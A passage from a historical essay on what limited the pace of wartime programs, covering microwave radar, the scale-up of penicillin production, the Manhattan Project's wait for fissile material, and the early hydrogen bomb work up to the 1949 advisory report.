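The absorption was the clearest physical limit on the radar program, but it affected only one late branch. Most of the other delays after October 1940 came from people and factories. Too few firms could make the parts, planes arrived late, requirements changed, and crews had to learn a new instrument. These delays followed one another, and each lasted months. The laboratory shortened some of them by bringing in manufacturers' engineers early and building the first sets itself.

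The lack of a suitable tube limited microwave radar before October 1940, and in the United States money could do little about it. Without the magnetron, the Allies would probably have used waves of around 50 centimeters for some time, since the British had an experimental set working at that wavelength in early 1940. The beam from the same antenna would have been five times as wide as at the magnetron's 10 centimeters.

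It is harder to say whether money could have produced the idea sooner. Laboratories around the world had worked on magnetrons for more than a decade without making a strong one, which suggests that it could not. But Randall and Boot succeeded within about three months of the Birmingham contracts, in a funded group with a definite target of 10 centimeters. Their solution borrowed from the klystron, which Stanford had made public only in 1939. The NDRC's history describes microwave radar as "undoubtedly ripe for the picking" by the time the MIT group took it up. Before 1939, some of the ingredients were missing, so researchers with a larger budget would have had less to build on.

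## Mass production of penicillin, 1941–1945

Unlike microwave radar, which had to wait for a new vacuum tube, penicillin already existed when the American program began. Doctors had seen it work, but nobody could make enough to treat more than a few people.

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St. Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that mold on one of his dishes had killed the bacteria around it. He could not purify the active substance, penicillin, which broke down easily, and for a decade it remained a laboratory curiosity. A group at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began serious work on it in 1939 and showed the next year that it protected mice from deadly infections.

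The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the first patient treated for an infection with the Oxford group's penicillin, a policeman named Albert Alexander, who had scratched his mouth while pruning roses and developed huge abscesses. Doctors began injections on February 12, 1941, and he improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died. For later trials the group chose mainly children, who needed less of the drug.

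Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, estimates that the English research up to this point had cost about $75,000. The Oxford laboratory was growing mold in baths, bedpans and milk churns, and needed to process up to 500 liters of broth a week. By Costello's figures, it took about 210 liters to make a million units of penicillin (a unit measures its power against bacteria). That treated roughly one patient, so a full week's work was enough for two or three people. British chemical firms were busy with the war, so in July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley flew to the United States to find someone who could make more.

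### Better broth and better mold

Florey's contacts sent the two men to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialized in fermentation, the use of microbes to make chemicals. They arrived on July 14 and work began the next day, according to the USDA's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*. The building had no working air conditioning and the mold would not grow in the summer heat, so the first small batch came only at the end of the month, according to HistoryNet.

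Within a few weeks Andrew Moyer, the laboratory's expert on feeding molds, raised the yield by replacing the sucrose in the Oxford broth with lactose. He then added corn-steep liquor, a syrupy waste product of cornstarch mills, and the yield rose tenfold. The discovery was partly luck, because the laboratory had been assigned to find a use for the liquor and tried it in nearly everything it fermented. Later the Peoria staff also added phenylacetic acid, which the mold builds into the penicillin molecule.

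Penicillin mold needs air, so the Oxford group grew it as a thin layer on shallow pans of broth. Workers had to fill, seed, check and empty each pan separately, and a crop took about ten days. Growing more mold required more pans and more workers. One large tank could replace thousands of pans if the mold grew throughout stirred, aerated broth, but Florey's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged.

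Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria screened other strains and found one that gave acceptable yields in a tank. The laboratory then collected soil samples from around the world, but the best strain came from a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that it produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's strain.

Researchers at the Carnegie Institution exposed the cantaloupe strain to X-rays, and a group at the University of Wisconsin treated the best resulting mold with ultraviolet light. Both kinds of radiation change genes at random, and most of the changed molds are no better than the original, so the method depends on growing many of them and keeping the rare improvement. A laboratory can test hundreds of molds at once, but each round has to start from the best mold of the previous one.

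Costello's figures for broth give the yield at the beginning and end of this work. In between, the reported gains allow a rough reconstruction.

| Stage | Gain | Approximate yield, units per milliliter |
|---|---|---|
| Early process, 1939–1943 | | 5 |
| Corn-steep liquor | 10 times | 48 |
| Cantaloupe strain | 6 times | 290 |
| X-ray and ultraviolet mutants, lactose, phenylacetic acid and other changes | 7 times (the remainder) | 2,000 by 1945 |

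The intermediate yields are calculated as if the gains multiplied, but they may not have, since a new strain can respond differently to the same broth. Costello himself calls the comparison between the two end points crude. Still, the table shows that no single discovery accounts for the rise, and that the cantaloupe strain contributed less than the corn-steep liquor.

### From flask to tank

A 7,500-gallon tank holds about as much as 28,000 one-liter flasks. Engineers could not simply enlarge the flask, because cooling and aeration become harder as a vessel grows. Growing mold gives off heat, which escapes through the walls. A tank ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds a thousand times as much broth but has only a hundred times as much wall area, so it needs a cooling system. It also needs powerful stirring to carry air to every part of the liquid without tearing the mold cells apart.

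The air also had to be sterile, because a stray bacterium could ruin a whole tank of broth rather than the liter in a single flask. Pfizer, then a small Brooklyn chemical company, had already had problems with contamination when it was still using shallow vessels. The engineering magazine TCE Today reports that the company had to throw away entire batches after hauling them over the bumpy Brooklyn Bridge.

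Solving one problem sometimes caused another. Broth made with corn-steep liquor foamed badly when engineers blew air through it, until the drug company Squibb found an additive that stopped the foam. Penicillin also breaks down in heat, and manufacturers could lose as much as two-thirds of it during purification. They learned to extract it cold and freeze-dry it under vacuum. Cutting the loss from two-thirds to a fifth yields 2.4 times as much penicillin from the same broth.

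In *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, the historian Bud (2011) traces the engineers' deep-tank method to chemists who had been using molds to make citric and gluconic acid since the First World War. James Currie, who developed Pfizer's citric acid process, could not get deep tanks to work and settled for trays. In 1929 Pfizer began growing submerged mold in small flasks to make gluconic acid. A German paper of 1930 reported that mold grown this way converted 19 percent of its sugar in 40 days, compared with 90 percent in a shallow layer.

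During the 1930s chemists in Prague, Delft, Washington and Brooklyn improved the technique, citing each other's papers and sometimes licensing each other's patents. Moyer and his superiors at Peoria belonged to this network. Wartime money therefore paid for the last stage of about twenty years of work. A program that began in 1921 would have had to complete the earlier stages first.

Pfizer at first made penicillin in flasks and pans. Pfizer's Jasper Kane proposed switching to the deep-tank method that had worked for gluconic acid, which was a large gamble when materials were scarce. The company built a 7,000-gallon fermenter in the autumn of 1943. It also bought an old ice plant in Brooklyn, which already had the refrigeration it needed, and opened it as a penicillin factory on March 1, 1944, with fourteen 7,500-gallon tanks. According to the American Chemical Society's *Pfizer’s work on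 penicillin for World War II* (2008), the company was soon making more penicillin in a month than it had in all of 1943.

The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, took charge of penicillin production in 1943. It considered more than 175 companies and chose 21, which then got top priority for construction supplies. Gross and Sampat put spending on plants at $30 million, about 400 times Costello's estimate of what the English research cost. Private firms paid nearly three-quarters of the plant cost, with tax relief from the government.

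### Splitting the growth in output

The American Chemical Society gives these totals for US production. The last column assumes a million units per patient.

| Year | Output, billion units | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | 21,000 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 1.7 million |
| 1945 | more than 6,800 | 6.8 million |

Production grew fastest around the time the tank plants opened. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that American plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, a third more than in April and 250 times as much as a year earlier. Manufacturers had 2.3 million doses ready for the D-Day landings in June, according to National Geographic's *How World War II Put Penicillin Into Every Pharmacy*. Patients then needed eight injections a day, so if a dose meant one injection, this was enough to treat about 290,000 patients for one day. Most of the penicillin that went ashore came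 from Pfizer's ice plant. The government lifted the last restrictions on civilian sales on March 15, 1945.

Penicillin output rose about 324-fold between 1943 and 1945. Output is the yield per liter multiplied by the volume of broth, so if the yields are known, the growth can be split between better mold and more tanks. The average yields are uncertain, and the split depends heavily on them.

| Assumed average yield, units per milliliter, 1943 and 1945 | Growth in yield | Broth needed, million liters, 1943 and 1945 | Growth in volume |
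|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2,000 | 420 times | 4.4 and 3.4 | 0.8 times |
| 48 and 2,000 | 42 times | 0.44 and 3.4 | 8 times |
| 48 and 500 | 10.5 times | 0.44 and 13.6 | 31 times |

Costello's figures imply that the country needed less broth in 1945 than in 1943, which is hard to believe. By 1943 manufacturers knew about corn-steep liquor, so their yields were probably nearer 48 units per milliliter than 5. The 1945 figure of 2,000 also looks too high for an average. At that yield, Pfizer's fourteen tanks could have brewed the country's entire 1945 output in about nine fillings, yet many other plants were running. It was more likely the yield of the best broth of the time. The 500 in the last row is only a guess at a more ordinary yield.

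Even on that guess, better mold and better broth raised output as much as a tenfold increase in tanks would have. They required no extra steel, which the war had made scarce, and a company could use a new strain in an existing plant as soon as it had grown enough mold. The cost fell along with the volume of broth needed per dose. A hundred thousand units cost $20 in 1943 and less than a dollar by the end of the war.

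### The failed synthesis program

During the fermentation work, the government's medical research committee also backed a program to synthesize penicillin chemically, without mold. Its leaders expected this to be easier and cheaper than large-scale fermentation. They had a good precedent in Merck's experience with a B vitamin, for which synthesis had made extraction from natural sources obsolete. "Synthesis may make all this obsolete, but it may not," Bush said of the natural program, and he supported both.

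The committee brought in nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Many of the firms were already working on synthesis at their own expense, so the contracts provided no funding. The contracts set rules for patents and required monthly progress reports.

Chemists trying to synthesize penicillin first had to determine its structure. The molecule contains an unusual ring of four atoms that breaks very easily, which helps explain why Fleming's extracts were so unstable. Researchers established the structure only in 1945, with the help of Dorothy Hodgkin's X-ray studies of crystals at Oxford. The historian John Swann, whom Gross and Sampat cite, also blames the chemists' difficulties on poor exchange of information between the British and American teams and a shortage of penicillin to test. Synthesis and fermentation were therefore not fully independent efforts, because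 chemists and patients needed the same small supply until fermentation improved.

Fermentation also had the advantage of being useful before it worked well. A plant with poor yields still produces some penicillin, and every improvement produces more, while a chemical synthesis that fails at its last step produces none. The government closed the synthesis program once fermentation was working on a large scale, but the program's chemistry later helped researchers develop the modified penicillins of the 1950s.

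Costello argues that the synthesis program did harm by delaying fermentation. Nobody could patent penicillin itself, and the Department of Agriculture held the key patents on the deep-tank process, so a drug company had more to gain from a synthetic route that it could own. He thinks this is why two and a half years passed between December 1941, when four firms saw the department's patent application, and June 1944, when hospitals could buy limited amounts for civilians. The government settled the patent terms for synthesis in early 1944, and production met military needs within months.

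The timing fits Costello's argument, but Pfizer had built its first large fermenter before that settlement, and it had been part of the synthesis program too. The firms would have needed time to solve the problems of foam, heat and contamination whatever they thought about patents. Gross and Sampat also mention that Merck and Pfizer were cautious because they worried that penicillin mold would get into their other products and wanted more proof from Peoria before investing. Patents probably explain some of the delay, but Costello can't show how much.

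### Waiting for the mold and waiting for the plants

The mold's growth set a minimum time for each experiment. A crop took about ten days on trays and less in a tank, so a team that changed the broth or the strain had to wait roughly that long for a result. More laboratories could test more changes in each round, but they could not shorten the round unless they found a faster-growing strain. Still, a year allowed dozens of rounds, so growth was a small part of the total delay.

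Developing a process that worked at full size took longer than building the plant. The Peoria laboratory had the tenfold gain from corn-steep liquor by the end of 1941, but Pfizer did not have a 7,000-gallon fermenter until the autumn of 1943. In those two years, companies had to find a strain that would grow submerged, then work out how to supply air, control foam and cool the tanks. Some of these problems appeared only in larger tanks. Pfizer had a full plant about half a year after that first fermenter, partly because it bought a building that already had refrigeration.

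Earlier money would have helped less than these dates suggest, because in 1942 tray factories were the only kind companies could have built with confidence. Matching the output of May 1944 with trays, at 48 units per milliliter and ten days per crop, would have required about 700,000 one-liter vessels in continuous use. Lederle, one of the firms that did build plants for surface growth, had left the penicillin market by 1947 because it could not compete with tank production.

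Some of the two years was also spent waiting for companies and the government to commit. George Merck doubted that industry could make useful quantities until a meeting in December 1941, when he heard about the corn-steep result and said that his industry would do it. By June 1942 doctors had treated only eleven patients with American penicillin, which was little evidence for a large investment, and the War Production Board did not take over until 1943.

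The German effort shows how much government commitment mattered. Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist in Prague whose work on mold fermentation had influenced the Peoria group, learned of the Oxford results and developed a deep-tank process. He was an active member of the SS and later chaired the national committee for making penicillin. But the German government already had the sulfa drugs and gave the work little priority until the last months of the war, when it was too late to build a plant.

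## The atomic bomb and the wait for fissile material, 1939–1945

A penicillin plant with poor yields could still supply some patients, but an atomic bomb is useless without a full charge of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that releases its energy. Nobody had made either material when German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. By August 1945 the United States had made enough to explode three bombs, one in a test and two over Japan.

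Ord divides the six and a half years in between into three phases. In the first, the US government took no serious part. He puts this phase at about half a year, although his dates for it, December 1938 to October 1939, span closer to ten months. Three years of minor commitment followed, then three years of major commitment from September 1942.

### The years of minor commitment

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010) puts the government's first spending, in February 1940, at $6,000. University laboratories did most of the early research, and private foundations paid for most of it.

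More money could not have produced a bomb in 1940, because physicists still lacked basic facts. They did not show until March of that year that they needed to concentrate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, and they did not identify plutonium until early 1941. They also did not know how much material a bomb required. A French estimate in 1939 was many tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated an amount thousands of times smaller, and the British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practical and might be ready in about two years.

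The American program was slower to reach that conclusion. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, did not predict a bomb that would matter in the war. Briggs filed the British report without showing it to his scientists, as Marcus Oliphant discovered when he flew over to ask why nobody had replied. But Bush had received a draft in July and took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, so Briggs's silence probably delayed the program by weeks rather than years. The program had lost more time earlier, because it did not consider the approach Frisch and Peierls used until the British explained it, even though their calculation needed almost no money.

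By the spring of 1942 the program had a clear goal and plenty of money. In September the Army gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he secured a higher priority for scarce materials and a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated to buy. On December 28, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Bush had told him that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 but probably not sooner.

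### What the money bought

Ord puts the program's cost at $1.83 billion, just over half of it spent in 1944, when spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. The program cost about as much as nine days of the American war effort. Gosling gives a higher total, about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, or about one in 500 American workers. Conditions were poor and many people quit, so about half a million worked on the project at some point. The table gives each part's share of the cost.

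| Site or purpose | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (total) | 60% |
| — Gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| — Electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| — Thermal diffusion plant | 1% |
| — Test reactor | 1% |
| — Other | 8% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and crew training | 4% |
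| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, took 80 percent of the bomb project's money, ten times as much as research. About two-thirds of the spending went into building plants and a third into running them. A 1941 British report estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

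### Why uranium was slow and plutonium offered a second route

Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These isotopes, forms of one element that differ slightly in mass, behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by their difference in mass. The methods available in 1940 either enriched the uranium very slightly at each step or handled tiny amounts at a time. Gosling notes that one laboratory instrument of that year would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram.

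The work of separation can be divided among many machines, so 27,000 such instruments would have produced the gram in one year. In that sense the problem was a matter of money. But the program also had to find a machine that worked, build factories full of them and get the factories running, in that order.

Plutonium offered a way around the problem. A nuclear reactor turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago on December 2, 1942, produced only half a watt. The chemists had worked with specks of plutonium, and Hanford had to scale up their extraction process about a billionfold. The fuel was so radioactive that operators had to work by remote control from behind thick concrete. Even so, Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much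 as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

In May 1942 the scientific leaders had four ways of making fissile material: the reactor, and separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, electromagnets or centrifuge. They could not tell which would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all four at once. In November the project's managers cut the centrifuge back to limited research and moved the other three to full-scale construction without pilot plants. Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works on December 1, the day before Fermi's reactor first ran.

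### The Oak Ridge plants and the late idea of linking them

The electromagnetic plant bent beams of uranium atoms with huge magnets, which turn the lighter isotope more sharply. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding the first unit by July 1. Builders broke ground in February, a month before the engineers settled the design. The magnets needed a lot of copper, which was scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

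There was no pilot plant, so the faults appeared in the full-size one. In the last months of 1943 vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut down the first unit in December and sent its magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

The gaseous diffusion plant was in worse trouble. It depended on the lighter isotope passing slightly more easily through a porous barrier, and nobody could make a good enough barrier in quantity. Workers were already putting up the half-mile-long building that would house the barrier. In late summer 1943 the managers decided that the plant would enrich uranium only partway and that the electromagnetic plant would finish the job. That July, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had also warned that a bomb would need three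 times as much material as previously estimated. Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant.

A physicist working for the Navy, Philip Abelson, was developing a third process, thermal diffusion, which separates uranium using the temperature difference between a hot and a cold wall. Bush and his deputy Conant heard about it in 1942 and judged it too slow to contribute much. Groves estimated that making bomb material by this process alone would have cost at least two billion dollars. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it only for the first small step of enrichment and feeding the product to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant beside a power station that could already supply the steam. A third of the plant was complete and starting to operate 69 days after construction began.

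In a passage from his memoir, reprinted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), Groves could not explain why nobody had thought at least a year earlier of using one enrichment process to feed another. He guessed that everyone had been looking for a single process that would do the whole job. By the winter of 1944–45 his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, was coordinating all three enrichment plants so that each fed the next.

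Starting on this idea a year earlier might not have saved much time, because the electromagnetic plant had no working units to feed until early 1944. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalled congressional testimony that his process had shortened the war by seven days. He was quoting the estimate from memory, but a small gain is plausible because his plant reached full size only in early 1945.

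By then, more money could do little to speed up the work. That winter Groves proposed another diffusion plant and another electromagnetic unit, to be completed by February 1946. New construction thus took about a year even with top priority, so the uranium for a bomb in the summer of 1945 had to come from plants that already existed.

### Hanford

DuPont built the plutonium works, with three reactors and three chemical plants, on half a million acres beside the Columbia River in Washington State, far from any city. Labor was short and the final blueprints were late, so in the summer of 1943 the company stopped work on the chemical plants and moved everyone to the reactor site. At the end of that year, the chemical plants consisted of two large excavations. Workers began the first reactor in February 1944. The pause probably caused no delay, because the first chemical plant was ready in December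 1944 and the reactor had no fuel for it to process until then.

The reactor started up just after midnight on September 27, 1944. Its power began to fall after about three hours, and by the evening of the next day it had stopped. The following morning it restarted by itself, climbed to the same level and faded again. Xenon, a gas produced when uranium splits, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could begin again. DuPont's engineers had put in many more fuel channels than the scientists' calculations required, which some scientists had criticized as excessive caution. Fuel in the extra channels now let the reactor keep running despite the xenon.

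Operators removed the first finished fuel on Christmas Day 1944, three months after the start-up. Part of that time went to the xenon problem and part to the normal irradiation of the fuel, but Gosling does not separate the two. The fuel then had to sit in storage for several weeks while its most intense radioactivity died away. More money could not have shortened this wait, but it was a small part of a program that lasted years. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on February 2, 1945.

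### The stock of material, counted in bombs

The historian Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed how much material the plants produced and when. His uranium figures come from a graph in the Army's secret history of the project, which the government released on microfilm in 1977. Censors had blanked out the matching plutonium graph in a later release, but he found a barely legible copy in a Hanford database and estimated the values by counting pixels. He compared these estimates with a graph of Los Alamos's plutonium receipts that government researchers had published in 2010.

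The table gives both materials in bomb-equivalents, the number of bombs of the type used in August 1945 that each stock could supply. The uranium values are Wellerstein's. The plutonium values are the Los Alamos receipts divided by his figure for one plutonium bomb, and they date from up to three days later than shown. The totals include material that the laboratory had already used.

| Date in 1945 | Uranium shipped to Los Alamos | Plutonium received at Los Alamos |
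|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 0.41 | 0.1 at most |
| April 22 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| May 20 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| July 17 | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| August 12 | 1.26 | 3.9 |

The uranium bomb had a fairly simple design. Field tests in late 1944 eased most doubts about it, and Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945. Its designers were confident enough to skip a full test. The last of the uranium for the first bomb left Oak Ridge around July 17, and an American plane dropped the bomb on Hiroshima about 20 days later, on August 6.

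If Los Alamos had instead finished the design in mid-January, it would have had at most about a quarter of the uranium it needed. Oak Ridge had shipped 0.08 of a bomb's worth by November 19 and 0.41 by March 4. A straight line between those dates gives about 0.26 for mid-January, and the true figure was probably lower because output was rising. The rest of the uranium would still not have arrived until mid-July, so the bomb would have been ready on the same day as before, even with a design finished in January 1944.

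If the Oak Ridge plants had produced 10 percent more enriched uranium from the start, they would have completed the first charge roughly two weeks sooner. The supply of fissile material limited how soon the uranium bomb could be ready, so extra designers could not have helped.

Groves had foreseen this. In August 1944 he told General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, to expect a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945. Eight months later Groves (1945), in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, gave Secretary of War Henry Stimson the same date. He expected a second uranium bomb before the end of the year, then another about every 60 days. Wellerstein thinks there would have been enough uranium for the second by mid-September, though a straight line between his figures for September 9 and December 2 puts it nearer the end of September.

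The long wait was for the plants to start working, and had little to do with how much material each bomb consumed. Once the plants ran well, material came quickly. Oak Ridge did not finish shipping the first bomb's worth of uranium until mid-July 1945, but by December 30 it had shipped four. In a memorandum reproduced in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves expected output to rise from three bombs a month in August to seven in December.

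### Whether design held up the plutonium bomb

By contrast, the table shows that Los Alamos had about one bomb's worth of plutonium by May 30, nearly seven weeks before the first test on July 16, and had received more than two and a half bombs' worth by the day of the test. So a lack of material was not delaying the plutonium bomb at the end.

The plutonium bomb had to wait for a design. Los Alamos had first planned to build it much like the uranium bomb. In the spring of 1944 the test reactor at Oak Ridge sent its first samples of plutonium, and measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium would not work in that kind of bomb. On July 17 the laboratory abandoned the design. The only remaining option was a much harder method that it had at first given low priority.

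Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month around this second method. He created one new division to develop the bomb and another for its explosives, and kept the theorists working on both problems. Conant moved scientists to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired as many civilian machinists as he could find. The Army added enlisted men with technical training. The laboratory approved a design in March 1945, eight months after the reorganization, and scheduled a test for July 4, but the test took place 12 days late.

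Ord thinks this design probably would not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky. If so, a larger budget could not have replaced them. Adding staff did save the project some time, but nobody can say how many months.

The two constraints were also linked. Glenn Seaborg, the American who had led the discovery of plutonium, had warned that reactor-made plutonium might contain the troublesome impurity, but nobody could confirm this until a reactor had made some plutonium. The Oak Ridge test reactor had started running only in November 1943. A year of design work therefore began with a measurement that had to wait for fissile material, though only a very small amount.

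If Los Alamos had finished the plutonium design in January 1945, it would not have had enough plutonium for a bomb until the end of May. A test in early June would have used up the first charge, and the second was complete around June 27. With a few weeks to make and ship the parts, a plutonium bomb could have reached the Pacific in mid or late July, about two or three weeks before the Hiroshima bomb. Without a test, the gain could have been six or seven weeks. Any further gain would have depended on the supply of plutonium from Hanford.

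Solving implosion sooner might also have made a uranium bomb possible earlier, because implosion needed less fissile material. In August 1944 Groves had hoped to have small implosion bombs, using either uranium or plutonium, in the second quarter of 1945. By April 1945 he told Stimson that scientific difficulties had ended that hope. The claim that a finished design would not have moved the date is therefore true of the gun-type design Los Alamos used for uranium, but not of every design it was working on.

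Ord finds it remarkable that two such different bombs were ready within three days of each other after three years of work. He credits accurate planning and a budget large enough to rescue whichever route fell behind, though he allows for some coincidence. The stocks of material suggest that coincidence played a larger part than he allows. Oak Ridge held up the uranium bomb and Los Alamos held up the plutonium bomb, and the two delays happened to end in the same month.

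The timing of later plutonium bombs also depended on manufacturing. On August 10, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next one would be ready after August 17 or 18 instead of August 24, partly because the project had gained four days in manufacture. By then Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for more than three and a half bombs and had exploded two.

### Would centrifuges have saved a year?

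A centrifuge separates uranium gas by spinning it, which drives the heavier isotope outward. In the Scientific American interview *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford calls Groves's decision to drop this method in favor of gaseous diffusion a huge mistake. Benford, who first heard the argument from Teller, thinks six more months of work would have solved the centrifuge's problems and given the United States a bomb in the spring of 1944, more than a year before it got one. He read a great deal of the project's correspondence, but he was also promoting a novel based on this premise. Its hero is his father-in-law, who did the centrifuge calculations during the war.

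The centrifuge method failed despite early support. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion in 1941. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* describes what went wrong. Jesse Beams led the work at the University of Virginia, where his experimental machine achieved only 60 percent of the separation predicted by theory. The full-size model at the engineering company Westinghouse vibrated violently, and its parts kept failing. Harold Urey, the chemist in charge of the program at Columbia University, had estimated that a small plant would need 6,000 machines, but by the fall of 1942 the figure looked closer to 25,000. Groves ended the remaining research in January 1944.

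Later events support part of Benford's case. Wellerstein summarizes a 2012 article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security specialist, who found that a few modest changes later made the centrifuge reliable. Engineers had known most of the techniques needed since about 1900. Kemp blames an early design that nobody fully developed, not the technology of the day. Ord agrees that the wartime teams settled too soon on one basic design and only adjusted its details. The project paid for several methods at once but gave each to a single laboratory or leader, so no second centrifuge team existed that might have tried a different design.

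This shows that a working centrifuge was possible in the 1940s, but not that it was six months away. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, and his colleagues solved the problems in the early 1950s while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. They had far less money than the Manhattan Project. The American centrifuge team had enough money in 1941 but needed a better idea, and no one can plan when an idea will come.

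The manufacturing schedule also makes a bomb in the spring of 1944 unlikely. The managers cut the centrifuge back in November 1942, so six more months of work on it would have ended in May 1943. Westinghouse had said that it could deliver 1,000 machines a month, starting six months after an order. An order that May would have brought the last of the 6,000 machines for Urey's small plant in about May 1944. By Wellerstein's figures for the uranium bomb, the plant would then have taken about 17 months, until October 1945, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Urey's larger plant could have done it in under two months, but it required 40,000 to 50,000 machines, or about four years of deliveries at Westinghouse's rate.

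These dates may be too pessimistic. An improved machine would probably have separated more uranium than the one Urey had in mind, and the Army could have hired more manufacturers. Groves might also have ordered machines before the engineers had finished fixing them, as he did with the other plants. A centrifuge plant might then have beaten Oak Ridge by some months. A lead of a full year would have required all of this to go well at the first attempt.

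Using the uranium a year early would also have required a bomb that was ready to hold it. Los Alamos did not order the first test hardware for the uranium bomb until March 1944, and Benford's scenario has the weapon ready for use that same spring. The designers might have worked faster if they had expected the uranium sooner, but the design would probably still have become the step that set the date.

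## The hydrogen bomb and the missing idea, 1942–1968

Unlike the wartime centrifuge, which worked badly, the first concept for a hydrogen bomb could not have worked in practice. Scientists spent eight years on it, and for most of that time they did not know this. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to supply the heat. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Infamous Teller-Ulam Report (1951)*, Enrico Fermi thought of using a fission bomb this way as early as 1941 and told Edward Teller. The first full test came in November 1952.

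| Interval | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| First organized work to the advisory report against a crash effort | summer 1942 to October 30, 1949 | 88 |
| Report to President Truman's decision to go ahead | to January 31, 1950 | 3 |
| Decision to the calculations that undermined the old concept | to summer 1950 | 5 |
| Calculations to the first Teller–Ulam report | to March 9, 1951 | 8 |
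| Teller–Ulam report to the first full test | to November 1, 1952 | 20 |

The crash program took 33 months from Truman's decision to a test, and for the first 13 months it had no design worth building.

### The "Super", 1942–1949

In 1942, after a few weeks of thought, Teller decided that a fission bomb could not ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He and his colleague Emil Konopinski then found gaps in that reasoning, as Teller recalled in an article that Time summarized in *The Work of Many Men*. Konopinski suggested using tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily and could help ignite the deuterium. That summer Oppenheimer, Teller, Hans Bethe and others worked on the bomb, which they called the "Super".

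Several groups continued work on the Super at Los Alamos from 1943, but the laboratory soon made it a long-range project because the fission bomb was hard enough by itself. Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, wrote in 1954 that the division shrank from more than thirty scientists to eight in 1946 (*Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe 1989). Calculations that Teller's group made between 1944 and 1946 suggested that the Super would work, but they left out important factors because no machine of the time could handle the full problem.

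Teller also thought of two other ways to use fusion. He wrote a very pessimistic report on one of them in September 1947. The other, which used a little fusion to improve a fission bomb, worked but could not produce a weapon of the size he wanted.

### What the advisers knew in October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb in August 1949, and Teller and his allies called for an all-out effort to build the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer. On October 30 the committee recommended against the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Its members objected partly on moral grounds, and the majority feared that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". They also had technical doubts, which are more relevant to what a crash program could have achieved.

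The committee thought that no experiment short of a full test would add much confidence that a given design would work. More theory could help but not settle the question, and the country might need many tests to find a workable design or show that none existed. The committee still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of success within five years. It declined to rate any particular design, so the estimate allowed for one that nobody had yet thought of.

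For half a century most readers knew this report from a version with several words missing. Wellerstein (2026) restored them in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*, mainly from a 1995 book by Chuck Hansen, and checked their fit against a copy in Glenn Seaborg's published diaries. Seaborg, a committee member, was in Europe when it met. The committee presented its opposition as unanimous, although he had told the others that the country perhaps ought to build the bomb.

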